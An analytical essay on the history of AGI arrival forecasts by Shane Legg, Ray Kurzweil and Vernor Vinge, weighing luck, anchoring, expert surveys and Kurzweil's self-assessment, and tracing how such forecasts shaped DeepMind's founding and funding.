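The pattern suggests a simple way to produce a good-looking forecast. Anyone who said in 2005 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2021 to 2030. People who said the same in 1965 were predicting it for 1981 to 1990, and they were wrong. Legg's 2028 was 19 years away when he published it in 2009, and the midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years away in 1993. Kurzweil's date was 30 years away in 1999, which matches another old joke, that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, whom Vinge quoted.

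These calculations treat forecasters as independent, but real forecasters read each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later chart came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If 20 forecasters were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of at least one hit under the even spread would drop from 82% to 57%. Shared ideas also make hits cluster, so a second or third date close to Kurzweil's adds less evidence than it seems to.

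A smaller set of real forecasts gives a similar result. Nine entries on AI Impacts' list date from 2009 or earlier and give roughly a single year: 1988, 1993, 2017, 2021, 2023, 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2037. The 2023 date comes from Vinge's "thirty years", and 2028 and 2029 are Legg's and Kurzweil's dates. If nine people had picked years at random from 1988 to 2037, the chance of at least one date falling from 2027 to 2031 would have been 61%, and the chance of two or more would have been 23%.

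We also chose the five-year window because we already knew which dates looked good. People would be asking how Eder and Waltz had known if 2036 now seemed likely, or how Yudkowsky had known if human-level AI had arrived in 2021.

### Were the three men picked afterwards?

Kurzweil and Vinge were already well known before the 2020s, so the argument from luck is weaker for them than it would be if people had searched through old forecasts in that decade and kept the ones they liked. Forbes (2009) called Kurzweil "Singularity's 'main man'" and reported his date of 2029, while others expected to wait another 40 to 100 years. He had made his public bet in 2002. Vinge's 1993 essay had made "singularity" a common word among futurists.

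The chance that a particular person, chosen in advance, names a year in the window by luck is only 8% or 9%. Around 2000, the best-known people with dates for human-level AI were probably Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec. If all three had picked a year at random from 2000 to 2060, the chance that at least one would land in the window would have been 23%. Only Kurzweil gave a single year in the window. Moravec was by then saying 2050, and Vinge had given a range so wide that its last few years were very likely to overlap the window.

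A 9% chance is not very strong evidence against luck. It is also probably too low, because forecasts of some dates are more likely to become famous than others. A book that predicts thinking machines within the reader's lifetime will attract more attention than one that predicts them in 2150. AI Impacts found that people who volunteered their forecasts in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. According to *AI timeline predictions*, no forecast in the collection from before the 1990s was for more than fifty years ahead. Many doubters at the time said that AI was impossible, so they gave no date.

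The defence only partly works for Legg. His forecast is on AI Impacts' list, whose latest entry is from 2015, so somebody thought it worth recording well before ChatGPT. But the list includes many other people, among them Voss, who also worked on AGI and whose date had failed by 2017. More than half of the AGI researchers' forecasts in Armstrong's table were for 10 to 25 years ahead, which in 2009 meant 2019 to 2034. It wouldn't have been hard to find someone in that group with a date like Legg's.

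Legg stands out today mainly because he co-founded DeepMind. That is a fairer reason to single him out than his date, since he didn't become a co-founder because of his forecast. But TIME and Patel asked him about the forecast in 2023, after it had started to look plausible. A DeepMind founder who had predicted 2060 would probably have received fewer questions about it.

### What happened at Stanford in 2000?

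Kurzweil often recalls a Stanford conference to show how isolated he was. By his account, about 80% of the several hundred AI experts there expected AGI to take a hundred years. In the Barcelona talk in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that Stanford had organized the conference because of his prediction, and that he was the only person who expected AGI by 2029.

He had told the story differently in an earlier panel discussion, Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*. There he said that the consensus in a poll at the conference was "hundreds of years, if ever", and that 25% of the experts thought it would never happen.

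The meeting was almost certainly a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", held on 1 April 2000. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, describes a free public event that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organized around recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec. Six other people were to speak, including an astronomer, a magazine editor and a nanotechnology researcher. An attendee reported a crowd of 700 to 800 (Ceptual Institute, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, 2000). Some of them were surely AI researchers, but this was a public audience rather than a gathering of several hundred experts.

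The speakers were not a fair sample of expert opinion either. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that they disagreed about the time frame, but that no one seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would eventually be possible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because he had stacked the panel and invited no serious naysayers.

Kurzweil was less alone there than he remembers. In organism.earth's transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a speaker who is evidently Moravec describes robots that would develop over several decades, "thirty, forty years even". He said this was about the same time scale as the speakers had all been talking about, though only some of them had spoken by then. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, was more doubtful. According to notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), he didn't believe software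 was improving nearly as fast as hardware.

Neither those notes nor the attendee's report mentions a poll. Someone may still have asked for a show of hands that nobody recorded. The hundred-year figure could also come from the title, which focused everyone on 2100. Without a record of the question or the votes, the story is poor evidence of what AI experts believed in 2000.

Better evidence supports Kurzweil's broader point that most experts expected a much longer wait than he did. At a Carnegie Mellon meeting around the same time, Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true. His reason, quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, was that he didn't see that society was "willing to invest billions of dollars" in robots that exceed human capabilities. Companies have since invested far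 more than that in AI.

In 2006, organizers polled participants at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said computers would never do it. Many of the respondents were probably students. In the Worth discussion, Kurzweil gave the consensus of this conference as 50 years and took it as a sign that experts were moving towards him, but the actual answers were much more pessimistic.

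### How far off were the experts?

AGI researchers' forecasts were closer to Legg's and Kurzweil's than the rest of the field's were. In a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 AGI conference, 15 expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, while nine thought computers would never reach superhuman intelligence (Elhefnawy 2010). A third expected computers to produce Nobel-quality science by the 2020s, a forecast that looks much better after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

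| Survey | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | More than 50 years away |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 2040 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2012 | 2031 for AGI researchers, 2062 for other AI researchers |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2061, or 2138 with a different wording |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |

In 2016, 352 researchers took part in the first survey in the series by Grace and her colleagues. Their median forecast was 2061 for AI that could do every task and 2138 for AI that could do every occupation. Alexander notes that Grace considered these two ways of asking the same question. The 77-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion and came up with a number on the spot.

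The median then moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. GPT-3 came out during the first period and had already changed Branwen's mind, so most researchers seem to have reacted late.

Their forecasts of smaller milestones show the same delay. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. AI had done it by 2026. Three months after the 2022 survey ended, ChatGPT met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. That would also explain the cluster in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

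Kurzweil's 2029 was close to the middle of the collection of public forecasts, but it was an outlier among experts. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI when AGI would arrive, and Packt (2018) published the 18 answers he received. Kurzweil's date was the earliest, seven years before the next guess. The latest was 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been far more accurate than the experts, but that is a low standard. The experts' 2016 median forecast of 2061 would be 32 years too late, so even someone who had predicted AGI for 2000 would have been closer, missing by 29 years.

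## Is holding the date a case of anchoring?

Anchoring probably explains part of why Legg and Kurzweil kept their dates, but it doesn't fit either man perfectly. Legg publicly reviewed his predictions at the end of several successive years, and in November 2026 he raised his odds, but he never said what news would make him choose a later year. Kurzweil seems more to be defending a public commitment. He has bet money on 2029, counts his own near misses as successes, and has kept the date even while calling it conservative.

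### Why an anchored forecaster should still move

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin to a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

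People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting too little. A forecaster who worked out a date years ago and starts from it whenever he reconsiders is more like these students than like the subjects in the wheel experiment.

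*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical review of 2,601 measured effects, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or people had an incentive to be accurate, so the wheel experiment may exaggerate the problem. Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. Four studies in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* failed to confirm that people start at the anchor and adjust from there.

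Whatever the mechanism, anchored people still adjust their estimates away from the anchor. Those who saw 65 on the wheel answered 45. We should therefore expect an anchored forecaster to move the date in the right direction, but not far enough. Rounding to a whole year could hide one small change, but probably not fifteen years of small changes.

A forecaster might also keep a date because of reputational commitment. People know him for the date, and changing it would be embarrassing or expensive. Or he might have made a considered judgement that the good and bad news cancel out. The three causes predict different behaviour:

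| Cause | After disappointing years | After impressive years | Reasons he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moves the date later, but too little | Moves it earlier, but too little | Sincere, and much the same each time |
| Reputational commitment | Keeps the date, or loosens what counts as success | Takes credit, and may raise the odds | His record and his critics' mistakes |
| Considered judgement | Keeps the date only if other news was good | Keeps it only if other news was bad | Evidence on both sides, and what would change his mind |

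### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence on how good forecasters change their minds comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants who gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could change them until the question closed. The daily score was 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the person gave to what actually happened. Scores range from 0 for certainty in the right answer to 2 for certainty in the wrong one, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

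The researchers used half of each person's questions to measure how often that person changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they re-entered the same number. They then used these habits to predict the person's scores on the other half. The table shows the predicted scores for someone who is low or high on each habit (one standard deviation below or above the average). Lower scores are better, and someone with average habits and no training would score 0.36.

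| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question, not counting repeats | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 percentage points at a time, while the main group made two and changed them by 20.

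Legg repeated a forecast in this way in 2011, when he announced that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. But repeating forecasts had almost no correlation with accuracy on its own, because people who often repeated their forecasts also tended to change them often. It was associated with slightly worse scores only when comparing people who were otherwise alike, and not among superforecasters.

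People who often repeated a forecast made changes about as large as everyone else's when they did change one. Deciding whether to change a forecast therefore seems to be separate from deciding how much to change it, and refusing to change it isn't just an extreme form of caution. This is another reason to look beyond anchoring when a date doesn't change at all.

Small changes don't necessarily make people accurate. Those who made them had been more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, the final scores got up to 4% worse. Changes 20% to 30% larger would have improved the scores by 0.3%, which suggests that people reacted slightly too little to news. Augenblick and Rabin's test suggested instead that people change their forecasts too much, so the tournament doesn't show that forecasters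 in general are too stubborn.

These results may have only limited relevance to AGI. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days. Legg's forecast had 17 years to run in 2011, about 77 times as long, and Kurzweil's had 30 years in 1999. Tournament participants could also learn from their scores, and nobody had become famous for a particular answer. The researchers warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as they are in AI. They suggest that people's updating habits could help identify good forecasters on distant questions, including ones about disruptive technologies, but they didn't test this.

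If we nevertheless apply the tournament's updating habits to a 17-year question, a typical participant would change the forecast once and a superforecaster about four times. Legg has publicly changed his odds for 2028 once, by 15 points, so he resembles the typical participant. This comparison favors him, because he had far more news to respond to between 2011 and 2026 than forecasters have during most 81-day questions.

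### Did Legg say what would change his mind?

Legg certainly checked his forecast. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, one of his annual reviews, he planned to spend most of 2010 studying whether machine learning could do the job of the brain's cortex, and he expected to have a clearer picture by his next review. This suggests he was open to changing his mind.

But Legg didn't say which findings would lead to a later date. His 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI by the end of 2019 could have served as a test if he had said how a miss would change his main date, such as by moving it two years. His next recorded estimate after the deadline, in 2023, was the same 50% by 2028. Vinge did a little better in 2003, when he named two trends to watch.

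A 2009 exchange with Carl Shulman also suggests that Legg sometimes gave contrary evidence too little weight. When Shulman raised Josh Tenenbaum's disagreement, Legg answered that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which he thought unlikely to help much with AGI. Asked about his exposure to the field, Legg said he hadn't had a lot and that the work he had seen seemed "shaky and speculative". Tenenbaum's doubts about the date still had some value, even though Legg was right that progress would come from machine learning instead.

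Concern for his reputation can't explain why Legg kept his date in those early years. He knew that talk of human-level AI could get a researcher labelled a crank, so dropping the forecast would have been safer. After 2023 his incentives were different, because people admired his consistency and he had more to lose by changing the date. A news story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* emphasized that he was "holding firm" after more than a decade.

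His revision in November 2026 shows that he could still change his forecast. It is weaker evidence that he wasn't holding to a date to protect his reputation, because the revision made his old forecast look better. The long period without AGI was a harder test. He has never publicly moved his headline date later because of disappointing news, or explained how he weighed the years without AGI against the progress.

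### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

Kurzweil agreed in advance on what would make him lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but he has also argued that losing wouldn't prove him wrong. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil describes a film he made in which an AI named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor would win the bet in that case, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because critics expect such a machine to take centuries, if it is ever built.

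Kurzweil has a point, since a four-year error would be small compared with theirs. But someone who has decided that 2033 is close enough has little reason to change 2029 to 2031 when progress is slower than expected.

Kurzweil used the same category to score 147 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct because they would probably come true within a couple of years, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. IEEE Spectrum reports that in an earlier count he put 102 of 108 predictions, or 94%, in those two groups.

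Some of his marks are generous. He marked as correct his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, partly because people carried devices in their pockets. He also marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, counting cameras and music players as computers. Other marks are fair. For example, phone apps that translated speech were not on sale in mid-2009 but were popular by December.

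Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, giving credit for predictions that came true by 2011. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings but did not work in random order.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19 and to judge only whether a statement was true, so even a trivial one such as "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success.

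| Who marked the predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 65% |

The percentages depend on how the predictions are split into statements. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so an obvious remark offset a failed prediction. Splitting can also lower his score, because statements that depend on the same wrong assumption all fail together. Such differences make it hard to say exactly how accurate he was, but they can hardly explain a drop from 86% to 42%.

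Armstrong still thought 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and he suspected that most people's 1999 forecasts for 2019 would have been far less accurate. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Kurzweil's poor self-assessment matters more for the question of anchoring. Missed predictions should make a forecaster reconsider his other dates, but Kurzweil recorded only three of 147 as wrong. He also uses the score to defend 2029. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* summarizes a podcast in which he said that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct "within one year".

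The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis also repeats the figure, in an article quoted by Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists. Diamandis and Kurzweil founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, and IEEE Spectrum observes that such ventures rely on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision. Kurzweil therefore has a motive to keep his date, though he may still be sincere.

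Kurzweil's accuracy, as marked by the volunteers, fell from 42% for ten-year predictions to 24% for twenty-year ones. A typical thirty-year prediction might do worse still, but his prediction for 2029 may not be typical. One reader of Armstrong's results argued that Kurzweil had mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software. For instance, he had predicted the wide use of neural networks, which few people would have expected in 1999.

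Other readers thought that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If his predictions always come true ten years late, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 instead of 2029. If they take twice as long as he expects, it would arrive in 2059. Nobody has shown that his errors follow either pattern.

The strongest evidence that Kurzweil is defending a commitment, rather than anchoring, is his remark in 2024 that 2029 was conservative. If he believed that, his best guess was earlier than 2029, so he seems to have published a year other than his best guess. An anchored forecaster would publish a sincere best guess that was too close to 2029. Kurzweil may now treat 2029 as a latest date rather than a best guess, but he hasn't announced such a change.

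### The stopped clock

A person who never changes a predicted date will look wise if everyone else's estimates happen to move towards it, just as a stopped clock shows the right time twice a day without measuring anything.

Between 2020 and February 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from around 2070 to 2033, closer to Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029. It also moved closer to 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky once expected a singularity that didn't happen. This kind of shift makes every early date look better, regardless of how the forecaster arrived at it.

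If general opinion later moves to someone's fixed date, that is some evidence that they had good reasons for it. Suppose 100 people hold fixed early dates, ten of them for good reasons, and general opinion eventually moves to the dates of six of those ten and 18 of the other 90. Six of the 24 people who now look right had good reasons, so agreement has raised the chance that any one of them did from 10% to 25%. Luck is still the more likely explanation. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how many lucky guessers there are for each person with insight.

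Anyone who counts this agreement in Legg's favour should also count disagreement against him. In the year before February 2026, the Metaculus median shifted later by two years, away from his date. Neither that shift nor the earlier one towards it shows whether he had any special insight. To tell whether a forecaster is following the evidence or just repeating a date, we have to look at what they did when the evidence changed.

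### When ignoring the news is right

The best argument for keeping a date is that much of the news about AI is noise. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, became well known for its early date. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* reports that they later moved their median for AGI from 2027 to about 2030 because companies were slower than expected to put AI agents to use in 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his forecast earlier again, and by August 2026 his median for an automated coder was November 2027.

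Although the forecasts are for different milestones, the changes largely reversed each other, and someone who had kept to 2027 throughout would have ended up with nearly the same date. The revisions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the slow adoption of agents in 2025 was real evidence and 2026 could have been slow too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also published their reasons, so readers can judge each revision.

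It makes sense to ignore the news when it is a much less precise guide than the existing forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2028, with a standard deviation of three years, and a disappointing year of news suggests 2031, with a standard deviation of nine years. The correct method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard deviation. The news then gets a tenth of the total weight and moves the date by only 0.3 years, so the forecaster can reasonably go on saying 2028.

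If ten years in a row each independently suggest 2031, however, their combined weight is 10/19, and the date should move by 1.6 years. Legg can therefore defend his silence after any one bad year by citing noise, but he can defend keeping the date over the whole period only if good news offset the wait.

Kurzweil can't easily use this defence, because he believes the trend behind his forecast has very little noise. In his 2010 review he called the growth in computing per dollar "perfectly smooth" and wrote that wars and recessions didn't disturb it. If the trend is that reliable, a large departure from it is a strong reason to reconsider the forecast. By 2025, $1,000 bought at most a twelfth of the computing he had expected by 2023, but he still said 2029.

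## Did the dates help to bring about what they predicted?

Legg's forecast helped to create DeepMind, and DeepMind probably made AI progress somewhat faster. Few other such links are as well supported. Most of the founders and investors people connect with Kurzweil or Vinge took only the general idea of superhuman machines from them, and several acted on their own dates. Much of the progress since 2012 came from internet text and pictures, graphics chips made for games, and products that people wanted to buy, none of which were created to meet a forecast. Acting on the dates may have brought AGI closer by a year or so, but it couldn't make it arrive in a particular year.

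### From a forecast to a company

Legg is the clearest case. TIME reports that he took his forecast seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he started a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. He was about 29 and at the time expected human-level AI in 2025, well within his working life, which gave him more reason to hurry than a date of 2100 would have. He then took a research post in London, where he met Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

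Legg might have become an AI researcher anyway, since he had already worked for Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build thinking machines. We also have only his own account of his motives. But that account fits what he did, and his blog shows that he held the forecast before DeepMind existed.

DeepMind's founders planned around a similar date. Hassabis told Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, that in 2010 they had thought of DeepMind as a 20-year project, ending in 2030. In a 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he connected this plan with Legg's blog posts and said the founders had arrived at about 20 years by extrapolating computing power and progress in algorithms. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he also said his view had hardly changed since then and there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. By October he had shortened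 that to two or three years.

Hassabis had wanted to build AI long before he met Legg. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he traced the ambition to his teens, when he read science fiction, biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and machines. He said he would have worked on AI in a university if DeepMind had failed. Legg's forecast therefore probably affected when Hassabis thought the project could succeed, but not whether he wanted to try.

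Legg also used his forecast to choose staff. He told TIME he would tell job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and watch how they reacted. Many people found the idea "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking far beyond existing technology. By 2023, an internal AGI community he founded had around 600 members, about a quarter of the company.

This probably gave DeepMind a more determined staff, but early on it must also have deterred good people. In a 2022 podcast, which *DeepMind* excerpts, Legg recalled researchers who rolled their eyes and walked away when he mentioned AGI. Some of them applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. He told Patel that the company's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, would only work on safety part-time, because giving up other research might have hurt his career.

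### The first two million pounds

DeepMind's business plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, confused British venture capitalists. The founders needed an investor who already took AGI seriously. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, did, and he funded the Singularity Summit, the conference series that Kurzweil had helped to start. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 Summit, mainly so that he could have a minute with Thiel.

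Millicosm's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, says that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest at a party by talking about chess. He said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day.

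Yudkowsky has written that reading a passage by Vinge as a teenager made him decide to devote his life to the singularity. The institute he helped to found ran the Summit, so DeepMind met its first big investor through a network that Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas had helped to create. None of these accounts suggests that anyone invested because of the years 2028, 2029 or 2030.

Thiel's own reason was worry that the singularity would take too long, rather than confidence in an early date. At the 2009 Summit he called this his biggest fear for the future, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, also of Mallaby's history, adds that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind partly because so few people agreed with its founders. By late 2012 he considered AI too expensive and too mainstream, and stopped investing. If more investors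 had believed Legg's date in 2010, DeepMind could have raised money more easily, but Thiel might have been less interested.

The sums were small. Hodson puts the first round at £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million, or 70%. Business Insider's figure of $2.25 million is about the same as Thiel's contribution. Jaan Tallinn invested later, though people often name him as one of DeepMind's original backers. According to a correction in the comments under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

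In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for about $600 million. According to the LessWrong review, Facebook had offered more, but after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis also disliked raising money, and Google credibly promised enough computing power. In 2017 alone, DeepMind lost £282 million, 141 times what it had raised in its first round. Thiel's money got the company started, but Google paid for nearly all of its research.

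### What others took from Kurzweil and Vinge

Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he first became interested in AI at college, after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book gives the date 2029, so he knew it by the time he graduated in 2006. He then spent years studying salamander nerve cells for a doctorate in biophysics. He moved to AI in 2014, after neural networks had begun to do well at recognizing images, and he remembers thinking, "Wow, this really works." The book introduced him to the idea, but those results led him to change careers. He probably would not have waited eight years if he had felt bound by the date.

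Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is an even better example of someone who took the idea without the date. Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive, recalls that Son talked about the singularity the first time he invited Sama to dinner (Newsio, 2025). But in 2017 Son expected machines to surpass people by 2047 (Shead, *This Japanese Billionaire Thinks Computers Will Be Smarter Than Humans*), which is much closer to Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, than to his date for human-level AI, 2029. By October 2023, Son expected AGI within ten years (Taylor, 2023, *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*). Like many other people, he brought his date forward after ChatGPT was released.

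The evidence about OpenAI's founders is weaker. Sam Altman often uses Vinge's word "singularity", and *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a recent example. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to discuss the year in which humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. So he knew of such dates, but a fifty-year range isn't much use for planning a company. Ilya Sutskever came to the field through Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory, and Hinton thought Legg's forecast was crazy. No known document shows Sutskever or Elon Musk taking a date from Kurzweil or Vinge.

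Musk was reacting to DeepMind. He invested in it early and, according to the LessWrong review, may have prompted Google's purchase by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. He tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and resented losing it. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman argued that people would almost certainly develop AI no matter what, so it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. The two founded OpenAI that December with Sutskever and others.

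Google hired Kurzweil himself in December 2012, and Fortune (2017) describes him as a director of engineering. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Peter Diamandis says he helped Kurzweil get the job by introducing him to Page. The article advertises an event with Kurzweil, so Diamandis had a reason to play up the connection. Page didn't need Kurzweil to interest him in AI. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Kurzweil led a group working on language at Google, but other researchers there invented the transformer.

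O'Keefe (2007) reports in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* that Bill Gates twice invited Kurzweil to dinner to ask about the future of technology. TIME recalls that Gates also called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. Neither the dinners nor the praise shows that Gates invested or planned differently because of the 2029 date.

| Person | What he did | What influenced him |
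|---|---|---|
| Legg | Took a doctorate and co-founded DeepMind | A date, his own |
| Hassabis | Planned DeepMind as a 20-year project | A date, for the schedule. His interest in AI was older |
| Thiel | Provided most of DeepMind's first funding | The general idea, and fear that it would come too late |
| Dario Amodei | Moved to AI in 2014 and later co-founded Anthropic | The general idea, then the success of neural networks |
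| Son | Invested heavily in technology | The general idea, with dates of his own |
| Altman | Co-founded OpenAI | Familiarity with the idea, and concern about Google |
| Musk | Invested in DeepMind, then co-founded OpenAI | DeepMind itself |
| Page | Ran Google when it hired Kurzweil and bought DeepMind | Acquaintance with Kurzweil, and a much older interest in AI |
| Gates | Asked Kurzweil for his views | Acquaintance |

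### When is a forecast self-fulfilling?

The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of the same name. He defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way that makes the belief come true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay them all at once.

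Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start: in his example, the bank would have survived if nobody had heard the rumour. Legg's 2028 prediction is therefore self-fulfilling only if AGI would have come later had nobody believed the date. If AGI would have arrived in 2028 anyway, the prediction was correct but not self-fulfilling, even if Legg inspired many people.

A predicted date can bring AGI closer only if people believe it and the belief leads some of them to found companies or invest money that they would otherwise have put elsewhere. Those companies must then buy computing power, hire researchers and produce results that others wouldn't have reached just as soon.

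The computer chip industry shows how strong such an effect can be. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on this trend, which gave the size of the components for each future generation of chips and listed the problems that engineers still had to solve.

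A chipmaker can't produce smaller components until other companies supply the machines, chemicals and design software, so it helps if all of them aim for the same year. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew that it would lose business to competitors if it fell behind the law's schedule.

The AGI dates never worked like Moore's law, which gave engineers a new target every two years. Kurzweil, Vinge and Legg each named a distant year, with few milestones before it. No supplier designed a chip to be ready for AGI in 2028. The three also predicted different events, so a company trying to meet the dates wouldn't have known exactly what to build.

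AI companies eventually got something more like Moore's law. At OpenAI, Amodei helped to develop scaling laws, which describe how a neural network improves with its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Companies can use these laws to estimate how much better a larger model will be before paying to train it. But Hassabis told Patel that a company should increase computing power by at most about tenfold from one generation to the next, because predictions made further ahead sometimes fail. Companies could therefore plan one generation at a time without agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

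### Would AI have been slower without DeepMind?

DeepMind nearly failed even with Thiel's money. Its first big project was a program that learned to play the Atari game Pong from only the pixels on the screen. Hassabis recalls that for months it couldn't win a point. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he began to wonder whether they were ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won its first point, and soon whole games. With 70% less funding the company might well have closed before then, so Thiel's investment probably mattered far more than its size suggests.

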